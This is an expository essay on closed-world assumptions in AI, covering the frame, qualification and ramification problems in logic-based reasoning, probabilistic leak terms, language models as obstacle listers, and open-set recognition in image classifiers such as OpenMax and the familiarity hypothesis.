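Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬Broken(x, do(a, s)) → N(x, a, s)

These are frame axioms in disguise. The second, for example, is equivalent to the statement that if x is broken and nobody repairs it, it stays broken. Together, the four axioms are equivalent to a single one, where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or":

Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ P(x, a, s) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

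Under the successor state axiom, a fluent is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. The equivalence requires that no action can make the fluent both true and false, and that actions with different names are different actions.

The formula gives the right answer in each case. If the action makes x broken, P is true and so is the whole right-hand side. If the action repairs x, both parts of the right-hand side are false. If the action does neither, the right-hand side reduces to Broken(x, s), so x stays as it was. Persistence now follows from the axiom instead of being assumed as a default.

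Suppose a robot drops a fragile vase, opens a door and then repairs the vase. After the drop, P is true, so the vase is broken. Opening the door doesn't drop, explode or repair anything, so the vase stays broken. After the repair, it is intact. The designer doesn't have to state that opening a door leaves vases unchanged, because the axiom applies to every action a.

The household robot now needs one successor state axiom for each of its 30 fluents and, for each of its 10 actions, one axiom describing when the action is possible. That makes 40 axioms instead of about 600, not counting routine statements that different names stand for different actions. The successor state axioms are also of manageable length, because the length of each depends on how many actions affect its fluent, and usually few do.

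The method also handles the Yale shooting problem. A gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was neither unloading nor firing it. Waiting neither unloads nor fires the gun, so it is still loaded when the shot is taken, and the person dies.

### A closed list of causes

The step from "these actions break things" to "only these actions break things" is a closed-world assumption. Keith Clark took the same step when he completed the definition of a parent, and it can fail in the same way. If frost can also crack a vase, all three effect axioms about breaking are still correct, but the successor state axiom is wrong, so the program will conclude that a vase left outside on a freezing night is intact.

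Reiter's method assumes a complete list of the causes of change, but it allows the facts at the start to be incomplete. Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025) gives an example with toy blocks in which the starting facts include that some block is on top of block D but not which one, and there may be blocks that nobody has listed.

Reiter acknowledged the restrictions in the title of his 1991 paper, which includes the phrase "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". According to Soutchanski, "sometimes" limits the solution to simple, instantaneous actions that happen one at a time and have definite outcomes. The designer must also have found every indirect effect and written it as an effect of some action, which Soutchanski calls a strong assumption. For example, if a robot lifts a cup with a spoon in it, the program will infer that the spoon moves too only if the designer has provided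 for it.

Other people's actions also make it hard to know what stays unchanged. In *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, De Giacomo and Levesque describe a robot that opens a door. If the robot is alone in the building, it can safely conclude that the door will stay open until the robot closes it. But if other occupants open and close doors whenever they like, a successor state axiom that mentions only the robot's actions will give wrong answers.

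De Giacomo and Levesque attach a condition, or guard, to each axiom. The axiom for doors applies only when the robot is alone. A second axiom lets the robot rely on its door sensor, but only when it is in front of the door. When neither guard is satisfied, the robot draws no conclusion about the door. They point out that a security robot that closes a door and later finds it open can infer that it is not alone.

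That inference is reliable only if the list of things that open doors is complete. If the list omits draughts and one blows the door open, the robot will report an intruder who isn't there. Guards replace one large assumption about causes with several smaller ones, much as a database can declare particular lists complete instead of assuming that all of them are. This is an improvement because an engineer can check a claim about one door more easily than a claim about a whole building.

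Schubert doubts that Reiter's completeness assumption is true in realistically complex settings. A robot that goes to an object ends up next to it, but depending on its route, it may also end up next to other things nearby. So it is wrong to say that a robot is next to something only if it went there. Schubert prefers separate axioms for what is enough to cause a change and for what a change requires. For the robot, the second kind might be that it comes to be next to an object only if it went to that object or to something near it. This is vaguer but true, and it is often enough to show that nothing has changed.

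Schubert defends the general strategy against the charge that it takes "God-like omniscience" to know every relevant action. He thinks people need only practical certainty, which they often have. Someone who has been in a room for ten minutes knows whether anybody painted the walls, and a person planning to repaint them can keep others out. If a prankster hiding in the closet repaints the wall anyway, the planner can revise the record of what happened. Schubert also notes that axioms about effects are just as fallible, yet hardly anyone objects to using them. A painter with a brush, for example, may find that the paint has dried out.

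This defence is fair for rooms, where a person can see most of what goes on, but the corrections come after the mistake, as they did with the radars at Thule. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* also mentions that there may be no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents, which could be an ultimate limitation.

Schubert noticed that even the Yale story depends on an unstated assumption of this kind. Suppose the storyteller adds that another action either did or did not take place between the loading and the firing. This is true of every story, yet a listener will no longer feel sure that the gun is loaded. Listeners normally assume that a narrator has mentioned everything relevant, and the added sentence gives them reason to doubt this. Logic cannot justify the expected ending without some such assumption.

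### How does a robot know what is relevant?

Philosophers took up the frame problem in the late 1970s and gave it a much wider meaning. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world can update them when it acts so that they stay roughly true. He later described this as a deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot's database contains the location of the cup, the temperature of the room, the date, the colour of the teapot and many other facts. After moving the cup, the robot needs to update its location but not the room's temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot needs to update the spoon's location too. A simple robot could check every fact, but one with roughly human knowledge would have to go through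 an enormous database every time it moved.

Most symbolic AI programs avoid the search with what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates only the facts that its description of the action lists as changed. This is fast, but the robot may well overlook the spoon.

Jerry Fodor objected that, however fast a robot works, it cannot safely assume the other facts are unchanged until it knows it has found all the consequences of its action. He asked how it could ever know that, and compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

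Limiting the robot to relevant facts is difficult because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A designer could write rules for which facts matter in each context, but the robot would then need to recognise the context. Hubert Dreyfus argued that it can do so only by picking out relevant features, and that which features are relevant depends on a broader context, which the robot must also recognise, and so on in a regress.

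Fodor thought no rule could determine in advance which facts are relevant, because in principle anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else, as happens in science. His puzzle is how a reasoner works out what to look up. Search engines don't solve it. They can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has chosen those two words.

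Fodor also questioned the observation behind the persistence default, that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Murray Shanahan, who wrote *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997), replied that this causes no logical difficulty, because a single short axiom can describe the effect on all fridgeons. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Fodor's objection. "Most things don't change" is true only given a sensible choice of what to count as a thing, and the designer makes that choice before any logical reasoning begins.

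McDermott responded to the wider problem by arguing that people don't solve it either. Novice chess players often miss consequences of their own moves, although they have all the information they need, so a robot that stops reasoning too early would be making a common human mistake. Fodor accepted that people cut their reasoning short, but replied that this does not explain how they choose where to stop, and they usually choose well enough for everyday tasks such as making tea.

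Shanahan, Lifschitz and others regard the original, logical problem as largely solved, and the encyclopedia entry also describes it that way. The entry treats the philosophers' problem as a separate question that matters mainly to people who want to explain human thought or build a machine with human-level intelligence by storing sentences and reasoning over them. An engineer who only wants a useful program can ignore it. Critics such as Dreyfus reply that classical AI has succeeded only in narrow settings, such as chess, where the designers know in advance everything that could be relevant.

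The two problems are different but related, because Reiter's derivation assumes that somebody has listed every cause of change, and Fodor asked how anybody could know that such a list was complete. In chess, the rules establish that it is. For a vase in a house, a person has to compile the list from experience and may miss a cause such as frost.

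## Can everything that might stop an action from working be listed?

Ten of the household robot's 40 axioms describe when each of its actions is possible. Writing even one of these ten completely is very hard.

McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways their plan for telephoning someone could fail. The page may be missing from the phone book, or someone may have inked out the number. The caller may be blind. The telephone company may have printed the wrong number, or the other person may have got a telephone too recently to be listed. The phone system may be out of order, or the other person may suddenly be incapacitated. A designer could add a condition to exclude each of these, but McCarthy and Hayes could think of as many more as they liked, so they judged it impractical to exclude them one by one.

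The qualification problem is the impossibility of listing every condition that must hold for an action to work. McCarthy, in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated it with a rule that people who get into a boat and propel it to the far shore will arrive there. A critic points out that the boat may leak or have no oars. If the designer adds those conditions, the critic can then demand that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. The best-known example is a car that won't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, traces this example to McCarthy as well.

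Even with a complete list, someone would still have to check every condition on it. Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, note that drivers turn the key without a guarantee that the battery is charged or the fuel pump intact. Thielscher adds that even a driver who has inspected the tailpipe can't be sure it stayed clear during the walk to the car's front door.

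### Bridges, helicopters and sea monsters

In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, McCarthy explored the problem with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. How can everyone cross?

AI programs usually represent each stage of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The search starts at 331, and 000 can be reached in eleven crossings. McCarthy asked what justifies replacing the English description with those three numbers.

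John McCarthy imagined someone trying to solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by suggesting that the group walk half a mile upstream and cross a bridge. When the questioner objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. The questioner excludes bridges, and the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

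The solver is irritating, but he has made no logical mistake, because the puzzle doesn't rule out other ways of crossing or things going wrong. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence saying there is no other way across and nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people don't need to be told this. He wanted a rule of reasoning that would produce that conclusion.

### Circumscription

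His proposal, circumscription, is a rule for concluding that the things a program can show to have some property are the only things that have it. Let A(P) stand for the known facts about a property P, and A(Φ) for the same facts with another property, Φ (phi), in place of P. The rule is

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

where ∀x means "for every x". In words, suppose that Φ fits everything known about P, and that everything with property Φ also has property P. Then everything with property P has property Φ, so P has no extra members. The program may try any Φ it can express, which cuts P down to the things that the facts force it to include.

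To apply this to the boat, McCarthy treats obstacles as things in their own right. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program circumscribes the property of preventing the crossing. He works through the steps for a robot moving toy blocks, and they are the same for a rowboat. Suppose the program has two facts about obstacles:

- If the boat leaks, the leak prevents the crossing.
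- If the oars are missing, their absence prevents the crossing.

The program hopes to show that nothing prevents the crossing, so it tries a Φ that is true of nothing at all. The condition that everything with property Φ also has property P then holds automatically. The other condition, A(Φ), requires both facts to remain true when nothing counts as an obstacle, which is possible only if the boat doesn't leak and the oars are there. The whole formula therefore reduces to

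the boat does not leak ∧ the oars are not missing → nothing prevents the crossing

The program still has to establish the left-hand side, but it never has to consider the sea monster. The left-hand side may already be among the facts it has, or the program may circumscribe again, assuming that the known facts would show a leak if the boat had one.

If someone adds that the boat leaks, Φ can no longer be empty. The smallest Φ that fits the facts contains only the leak, so the program infers that the leak is the only obstacle and withdraws its earlier conclusion, another instance of non-monotonic reasoning.

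Circumscription is closely related to the rules for databases. Doyle (1985), in *Circumscription and Implicit Definability*, cites a proof by Reiter that for Horn clauses, circumscription yields Clark's completed definitions. Circumscription handles "or" better than Reiter's closed-world assumption does. If the program is given only the fact that a leak or a lack of oars prevents the crossing, the closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction, as it did with Felix the cat, while circumscription implies that there is exactly one obstacle but not which one it is.

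Treating obstacles as things also lets a model include an unlisted obstacle without identifying it. McCarthy challenged sceptics to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without treating obstacles this way. A program that treats them as things can use that sentence even if nobody knows what the other fault is.

Circumscription is a closed-world assumption about obstacles, because when nobody reports a fault, the program assumes there is none. Doyle describes this as assuming that if something were wrong, we would know about it. McCarthy wrote that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that the conclusion also depends on which properties the designer chose to describe the world.

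McCarthy acknowledged that puzzles come with a convention that nothing exists beyond what the text and common sense imply, so a solver can rely on there being no bridge. If six people really faced this problem at a river, a sensible person would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. Circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles, he wrote, while in life "it is a rule of conjecture". A puzzle's writer can guarantee that the list is complete, but nobody can do that for a real river. A cautious program might therefore base a plan on the conjecture and then look for facts that would contradict it.

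More than twenty years later, McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, set out about 20 variants of the puzzle as a test for logical languages. In one, each bank has a single oar, and two people need both oars to cross. In another, one missionary is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. People adjust to each variant after hearing one extra sentence, and McCarthy wanted a language in which a program could do the same without anyone rewriting the earlier sentences. He admitted that he did not know how to write a version that could accept all, or even most, of the variants.

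### Indirect effects and the potato

The qualification problem concerns what must be true beforehand for an action to work. The related ramification problem is the difficulty of stating all of an action's indirect effects, such as the spoon that moves along with the cup.

In Thielscher's example, someone puts a potato into a tailpipe. The direct effect is that the potato is in the pipe, and the indirect effect is that the pipe is clogged. A designer could write a general rule that a pipe with a potato in it is clogged, but such a rule has no causal direction. After the potato goes in, a program could satisfy the rule by marking either the pipe as clogged or the potato as absent.

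Thielscher therefore uses causal relationships that run one way. A potato arriving in the pipe clogs it, and clearing the pipe removes the potato. The program first works out the direct effect, a potato in a clear pipe, which breaks the rule. It then applies the causal relationships one at a time until the result breaks no rules. The designer writes the clogging relationship once, and it holds for every action that could put a potato in a pipe. The program will still miss any consequence that the designer left out.

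Thielscher showed that simply assuming as few obstacles as possible gives wrong answers, because an indirect effect of one action can be an obstacle to the next. Suppose someone tries to put a potato into the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. The expected result is that the potato goes in and the engine fails to start, which makes one obstacle. In another minimal model, something stops the potato from going in (perhaps it is surprisingly heavy) and the engine starts. That is also one obstacle, so minimizing obstacles doesn't rule out the unexpected result, the same fault as in the Yale shooting problem.

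His solution is to treat "something prevents this action" as a fluent. By default, nothing prevents either action at the start, and this stays true until an event changes it. Nothing has happened to stop the potato from going in, so it goes in. It then clogs the pipe, which prevents the engine from starting.

Thielscher also allows for actions that fail even though the reasoner has ruled out every cause it can consider. He calls these failures "miraculous", and the program assumes one only as a last resort. They may appear and disappear although nothing seems to have changed, which he attributes to the fact that we are not omniscient. His logic can therefore represent an unknown unknown after it has caused a failure, but it doesn't help predict one.

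### A probability for everything else

McCarthy had two objections to treating bridges and sea monsters as merely improbable. He doubted that anyone could assign a probability to the story of the missionaries and cannibals as a whole, which makes it hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that story. His more important objection was that people settle on the normal interpretation first. They usually don't include a sea monster in the sample space, the full set of possibilities among which to divide the probability, and probabilities can't help with a possibility that nobody has included.

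Tenenberg and Weber argue that the possible causes of failure do not need to be listed. If a car starts 95 per cent of the time when someone turns the key, then everything that can stop it, listed or not, accounts for the other 5 per cent. That figure already includes causes nobody has thought of, such as a potato in the tailpipe, in proportion to how often they occur.

Modellers use the same idea when they add a "leak" term to a list of causes, meaning one extra cause that stands for everything not on the list. (It has nothing to do with leaky boats.) Take some invented figures for a car on any given morning:

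| Cause of failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dead battery | 2% |
| Empty tank | 1% |
| Leak term: anything else | 2% |

If the causes are independent and each is enough to stop the car, the probability that it starts is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 95 per cent. A driver who finds that the battery and tank are fine can raise this to 98 per cent but no further. If the car fails to start, the probability that an unlisted cause is present is 0.02 ÷ 0.049, or about 41 per cent. In the earlier X-ray example, a leak term would have left some probability for an unlisted disease.

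Probabilities also avoid a fault in default rules. A program with the default rule that the car starts can apply it to every future morning and conclude that the car will never fail. Tenenberg and Weber point out that if each attempt independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of two successful starts in a row is only about 90 per cent. By the fourteenth morning, the chance that the car has started every time is below half.

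The weakness of a leak term is that its value comes from past experience. Thielscher mentions a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder", who puts potatoes into parked cars. A visitor who hasn't heard of the marauder will still use 2 per cent, which is far too low there. Tenenberg and Weber would switch to a more specific statistic where one exists, as when a car that starts 95 per cent of the time overall starts only 70 per cent of the time in cold weather. But somebody must first have noticed that the neighbourhood matters and collected figures for it. A robot trying an action for the first time has no figures to use.

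A leak term also doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A driver with a flat battery can look for jump leads, but there is no specific remedy for "anything else". The term also groups faults that only stop the car with faults that set it on fire. McCarthy's objection still has some force, because the sample space now contains "something else" but doesn't list the sea monster as a possibility.

### Writing the list by hand

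Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was the most ambitious attempt to write down common sense. His staff entered everyday knowledge by hand as logical statements, many of them defaults that allow exceptions. In 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By his death in 2023, it had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of statements.

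Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never became the general store of common sense that Lenat had planned. Its growth shows how badly an expert can underestimate the length of the list, though it doesn't prove that the list is endless. The project never reached a point where anyone could call the list complete.

### Asking a language model

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about things going wrong, so they may be able to list obstacles that no designer wrote down. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested part of this idea with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*.

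In one study, 112 online workers received the steps for 12 household tasks, such as serving water and washing a glass. Each worker picked a step and described something that might go wrong with it. Their 1,085 valid answers covered 12 to 24 distinct obstacles for each task. The obstacles to serving water included a broken glass, a tap with no water and a locked kitchen door.

A conventional planner, working under a closed-world assumption, first produced a plan for a simulated robot. Each step had a 10 per cent chance of meeting an obstacle. The system then queried GPT-3 about whether the step was still suitable, for example whether a robot should fill a cup with water if the cup is dirty. If the answer was no, the system added the precondition that the cup must not be dirty, and the planner ran again. If the planner found no plan, the system queried GPT-3 about other objects in the room.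 It added GPT-3's answer that a bowl can also hold water to the planner's knowledge, and the robot served the water in a bowl.

Six volunteers judged whether the resulting plans were acceptable. Ding and colleagues compared their system with five others over 150 trials per task:

| Method | Tasks completed | Obstacles handled |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with GPT-3 as adviser | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-3 writing plans as programs, with checks | 61.8% | 30.1% |
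| Planner with a fixed store of extra facts | 55.1% | 17.3% |
| GPT-3 planning with written feedback | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| Closed-world planner alone | 44.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3 planning without feedback | 10.2% | 0% |

The closed-world planner's 44.3 per cent is about what luck alone would give, since a plan with eight steps has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of meeting no obstacle. GPT-3 without feedback did much worse because it left out steps such as turning on the tap and included impossible ones such as "grab water".

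The combined system did improve results, but it still failed on nearly two-thirds of the obstacles. Many of those failures weren't caused by a lack of knowledge. For example, a robot can't repair a power cut even if it knows about it. The system handled around 70 per cent of the obstacles to setting a table, where the usual problem was a missing item that the robot could replace, but only 18 per cent of those to washing a glass. GPT-3 is also long out of date, and a newer model should make fewer errors of judgement.

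The larger limitation is that, by design, people thought of the obstacles and the simulator reported each one to the robot in words. GPT-3 only had to recognize that a dirty cup was a problem, which is much easier than thinking of dirty cups beforehand. A direct test of the qualification problem would be to have a model list the obstacles before the robot sets out, then count the obstacles that occurred but weren't on the list.

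*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) scored thirteen language models, from the very small Tiny Llama to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without giving them worked examples. Symbol grounding is the question of how symbols get connected to what they stand for. A good written answer about the frame problem is some evidence that a model can pick out what is relevant, but it doesn't show how many obstacles the model would miss in a real kitchen.

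Dietterich suggests that a foundation model can represent nearly everything people know. For the qualification problem, he is probably right about representation. Cyc's staff had to enter bridges, helicopters, sea monsters and potatoes in tailpipes one at a time, whereas a current model can already represent them all and could keep suggesting such possibilities indefinitely, like McCarthy's annoying solver.

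However, being able to represent an obstacle doesn't guarantee considering it at the right moment, as with the moon at Thule. A model that lists possible obstacles on demand also has to stop at some point, so Fodor's question of how a reasoner knows when it has considered enough still applies.

A longer list also produces more false alarms. Suppose a model lists 200 possible obstacles to making tea, and the robot checks each one with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so most attempts to make tea would be interrupted. McCarthy warned in 1980 that adding qualifications would make the rules for using a rowboat almost impossible to apply. To get anything done, the robot has to leave most of the list unchecked and assume that those obstacles are absent.

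## What does a classifier do with something outside its categories?

An image classifier's closed-world assumption comes from the last step of its calculation, in which the program turns scores into probabilities.

### Probabilities that always add up to one

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture in layers of simple calculations. One of the last layers produces a few hundred or a few thousand numbers called features. Roughly speaking, each feature is large when a certain pattern, such as a jointed leg, appears in the picture. For each category, the network multiplies every feature by a weight it learned in training and adds the results. The total is the category's logit, and a higher logit means a better match.

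A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If there are N categories with logits v₁ to v_N, the probability of category j is

P(j) = exp(v_j) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_N))

where exp(v) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power v. Because of the division, the N probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for anything outside the list.

Suppose a classifier has only three categories, and someone gives it a photograph of a stonefly and then one of a twig. The twig is long, thin and brown, so it resembles a stonefly slightly more than it resembles the other two insects. With invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

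| | Stonefly | Caddisfly | Mayfly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for the stonefly | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Logits for the twig | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities for the stonefly | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Probabilities for the twig | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The twig matches every category much worse, but softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, which are the same for both pictures. Dividing by the sum in the earlier X-ray example likewise removed the evidence that neither listed disease fitted.

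### Twigs in the net

Dietterich's group ran into this problem with its classifier for stream insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies every year, and experts have to identify each specimen at least to genus, which is slow and tedious. The group's program did well on photographs of its 54 kinds of insect, but when the researchers considered using it on real samples, they realized the nets would also contain leaves, twigs, worms and other insect species. According to Dietterich, there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect worldwide.

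The group had used discriminative training, which teaches a program only the boundaries between categories. Dietterich explains that these boundaries divide the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so even a picture of a leaf falls into one of them.

The researchers hoped that unlisted objects would fall near the boundaries, where the program's confidence is low, so they tried rejecting every low-confidence picture. A strict threshold rejected too many listed insects, and a lenient one accepted too many twigs. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were above 20 per cent.

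Error rates of 20 per cent can seriously distort a count, because most of a sample may fall outside the listed groups. Suppose a net brings up 1,000 objects, of which 200 belong to the 54 groups and 800 do not. If the program rejects 20 per cent of the listed insects and accepts 20 per cent of the other objects, it accepts 160 of each. Half of the objects it counts then belong to no listed group, and that excludes its mistakes between one listed insect and another. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable unless someone solved this problem.

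He also describes putting an anomaly detector in front of the classifier to screen out unusual inputs. In one test, the detector learned from examples of the letters A and B and then had to pick out the letters C to Z. It did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters.

### Open-set recognition

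Walter Scheirer and colleagues formally defined the problem in 2013. In closed-set recognition, every test picture belongs to a category from the training data. In open-set recognition, some pictures do not, and the program has to reject those as unknown while still naming the others correctly. Open-category detection is the part of this task that involves rejecting unknown pictures.

One remedy is to add an "other" category and train it on twigs and leaves. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) accept that this works for things people have thought to collect, but point out that nobody can train a program on every possible unknown object.

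Scheirer and colleagues introduced two ideas for measuring the difficulty. Openness describes a test by the number of unlisted categories relative to the number of listed ones. Open-space risk is the risk of labelling inputs that are far from all the training examples, though their definition did not specify how to measure "far". Softmax puts no limit on this risk, because raising one category's logit always raises its probability, however little the input resembles the training data.

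Bendale and Boult designed a replacement for softmax, called OpenMax, to limit the risk. It works as follows:

1. For each category, take the training pictures that the network classified correctly and average their logits for *all* the categories. This gives a typical pattern. A hammerhead shark, for instance, usually has high logits for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for baseballs.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures is from the average pattern. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The curve converts any distance into a probability that a picture is an outlier for that category.
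3. For a new picture, take the ten categories with the highest logits. Reduce each logit according to its outlier probability, with smaller reductions for categories further down the ranking.
4. Add up everything removed and make the total the logit of a new category, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the extended list. Reject the picture if "unknown" comes first, or if the highest probability is below a chosen threshold.

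The twig's logits are far from the typical stonefly's, so suppose OpenMax cuts its stonefly logit by 80 per cent, from 7 to 1.4, and leaves the other two alone. The 5.6 it removes becomes the logit for "unknown", which gets a probability of 95 per cent. If OpenMax cuts the real stonefly's logit by only 1 per cent, the probability of "stonefly" hardly changes, at 99.0 per cent.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network trained on labelled photographs from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The 80,000 test pictures included 15,000 from categories outside those 1,000 and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are meaningless to people but which networks assign to a category with near certainty. OpenMax handled 9,847 more pictures correctly than the plain network, and 3,450 more than softmax with a confidence threshold.

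Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk when distance is measured between patterns of logits. The proof is of limited help because an unlisted species of shark can produce almost the same pattern as a listed one, and they acknowledged that OpenMax will probably accept such close relatives. Ten years later, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues wrote in *COSTARR* (2025) that OpenMax and a similar method had turned out to be not much better than a good ordinary classifier.

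### How far ordinary accuracy carries over

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that networks that are better at telling their own categories apart are also better at rejecting things outside them. One might have expected the opposite, because such networks could be too specialized.

They measured rejection with a score called AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen listed picture as more familiar than a randomly chosen unlisted one. A score of 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. On the small benchmarks commonly used by researchers, the correlation between a network's ordinary accuracy and its AUROC was 0.95. On ImageNet, with networks of very different designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unlisted categories similar to the listed ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

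Vaze and colleagues then improved an ordinary classifier with standard techniques, such as longer training and more varied pictures. They also measured familiarity by the largest logit instead of the largest probability. In the example above, the stonefly and the twig have the same largest probability, but their largest logits are 12 and 7. On a benchmark with 20 listed and 180 unlisted categories, these changes raised the AUROC from 57.7 to 83.0 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the best specialized method.

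So a classifier that gets better at sorting listed objects also seems to get a good part of the ability to detect unlisted ones. How much depends on how similar the unlisted objects are to the listed ones. For a classifier of bird species, the AUROC was 88.3 per cent when the new species differed clearly from the listed ones and 79.3 per cent when they were similar. An AUROC of 79.3 per cent means that the program rates a new bird as more familiar than a listed bird about one time in five. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar old one.

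The number of unlisted categories mattered much less than their similarity to the listed ones. On ImageNet, increasing the number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points, while choosing similar categories lowered it by five or six. Openness is therefore a poor guide to how hard a test is, because it depends only on the number of categories.

The ImageNet figures should be read with some caution. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that over 40 per cent of the pictures meant to fall outside the listed categories in those tests actually overlap with them. A detector that rates such a picture as familiar is right but is scored as wrong. The bird results, which don't use those pictures, show the same effect of similarity.

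### An elephant with wings

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that the largest logit works as a novelty signal because it detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. On this account, if a network has never been trained on elephants, a picture of one gets low logits because the elephant's head does not activate the features of any animal among the network's categories. The trunk and tusks do not contribute, since the network has no features for them.

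In a test with six listed and four unlisted categories, pictures from the listed categories strongly activated about ten features on average, and the others only about six. With the features as coordinates, training moves the listed categories outwards into separate clusters, while most unlisted pictures stay near the centre. This explains why standard methods for finding outliers do badly here. In one experiment that Dietterich reports, two such methods had AUROCs of 51 and 44 per cent, no better than guessing, while using the largest logit as the score gave 72 per cent.

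Dietterich and Guyer also wanted to know whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. They trained a network on eight categories, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven others, including cats and buses. The pictures came with outlines of the objects, so the researchers could copy each picture and heavily blur only the object. If this blurring changes a feature, the feature must depend at least partly on the object.

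They sorted the features by whether blurring weakened or strengthened each one and whether it counted for or against a category. For the unlisted picture with the lowest top logit, they then calculated how much each kind of feature had reduced that logit, compared with an average picture of the category the network chose.

| Effect of blurring the object | Feature counts | Reduction in the logit |
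|---|---|---|
| Weakens the feature | for the category | 6.232 |
| Strengthens the feature | against the category | 1.114 |
| Weakens the feature | against the category | 0.130 |
| Strengthens the feature | for the category | 0.050 |

About 83 per cent of the total reduction came from weaker than usual activation of features that normally respond to the object and count in the category's favour. If the network had been detecting unfamiliar parts, features that respond to the object and count against the category should have contributed more, but they contributed only 0.130.

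This picture was chosen as the extreme case, but the pattern held across all 857 unlisted pictures. Features that respond to the object and count toward the category accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit. These features were stronger than average in the unlisted pictures that the network scored as most familiar, which are the ones a detector would miss.

The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred pictures of listed objects with clear pictures of unlisted ones, the AUROC fell from 67 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A classifier may therefore mistake a partly hidden dog for something outside its categories.

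The opposite mistake, accepting something strange as familiar, is more worrying. Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings. A network trained to recognize elephants will detect the trunk, the ears and the other features it has learned, so the elephant logit is high and the wings make no difference. For the same reason, a detector that scores a whole picture can miss a strange object next to a familiar one. The network cannot represent the wings, just as a database with no relation for cancellations cannot represent a cancelled flight.

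Dietterich and Guyer think this may be an unavoidable result of learning features from data that lacks the new categories. They compare it with a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal stripes. A cat raised with vertical stripes would later play with a rod that someone held upright and shook, but ignored it when the rod was held horizontally.

One remedy is to learn more features than the task requires. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network to recognize ten categories of picture and got an AUROC of 76 per cent. When they also trained it on 80 further categories, which they ignored when scoring, the AUROC rose to 89 per cent. But the extra training still improved detection of missing features, and pictures of unlisted objects still activated fewer features than pictures of listed ones.

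COSTARR, a method from Rabinowitz and colleagues, uses some of the information that the largest logit leaves out. A network that has also learned to recognize birds may well have a feature for wings, but the elephant category gives that feature a weight close to zero, so wings barely affect the elephant logit. COSTARR compares a picture's features with the average for the chosen category, both before and after the network applies the weights. A strong wing feature then makes the picture less similar to the average elephant.

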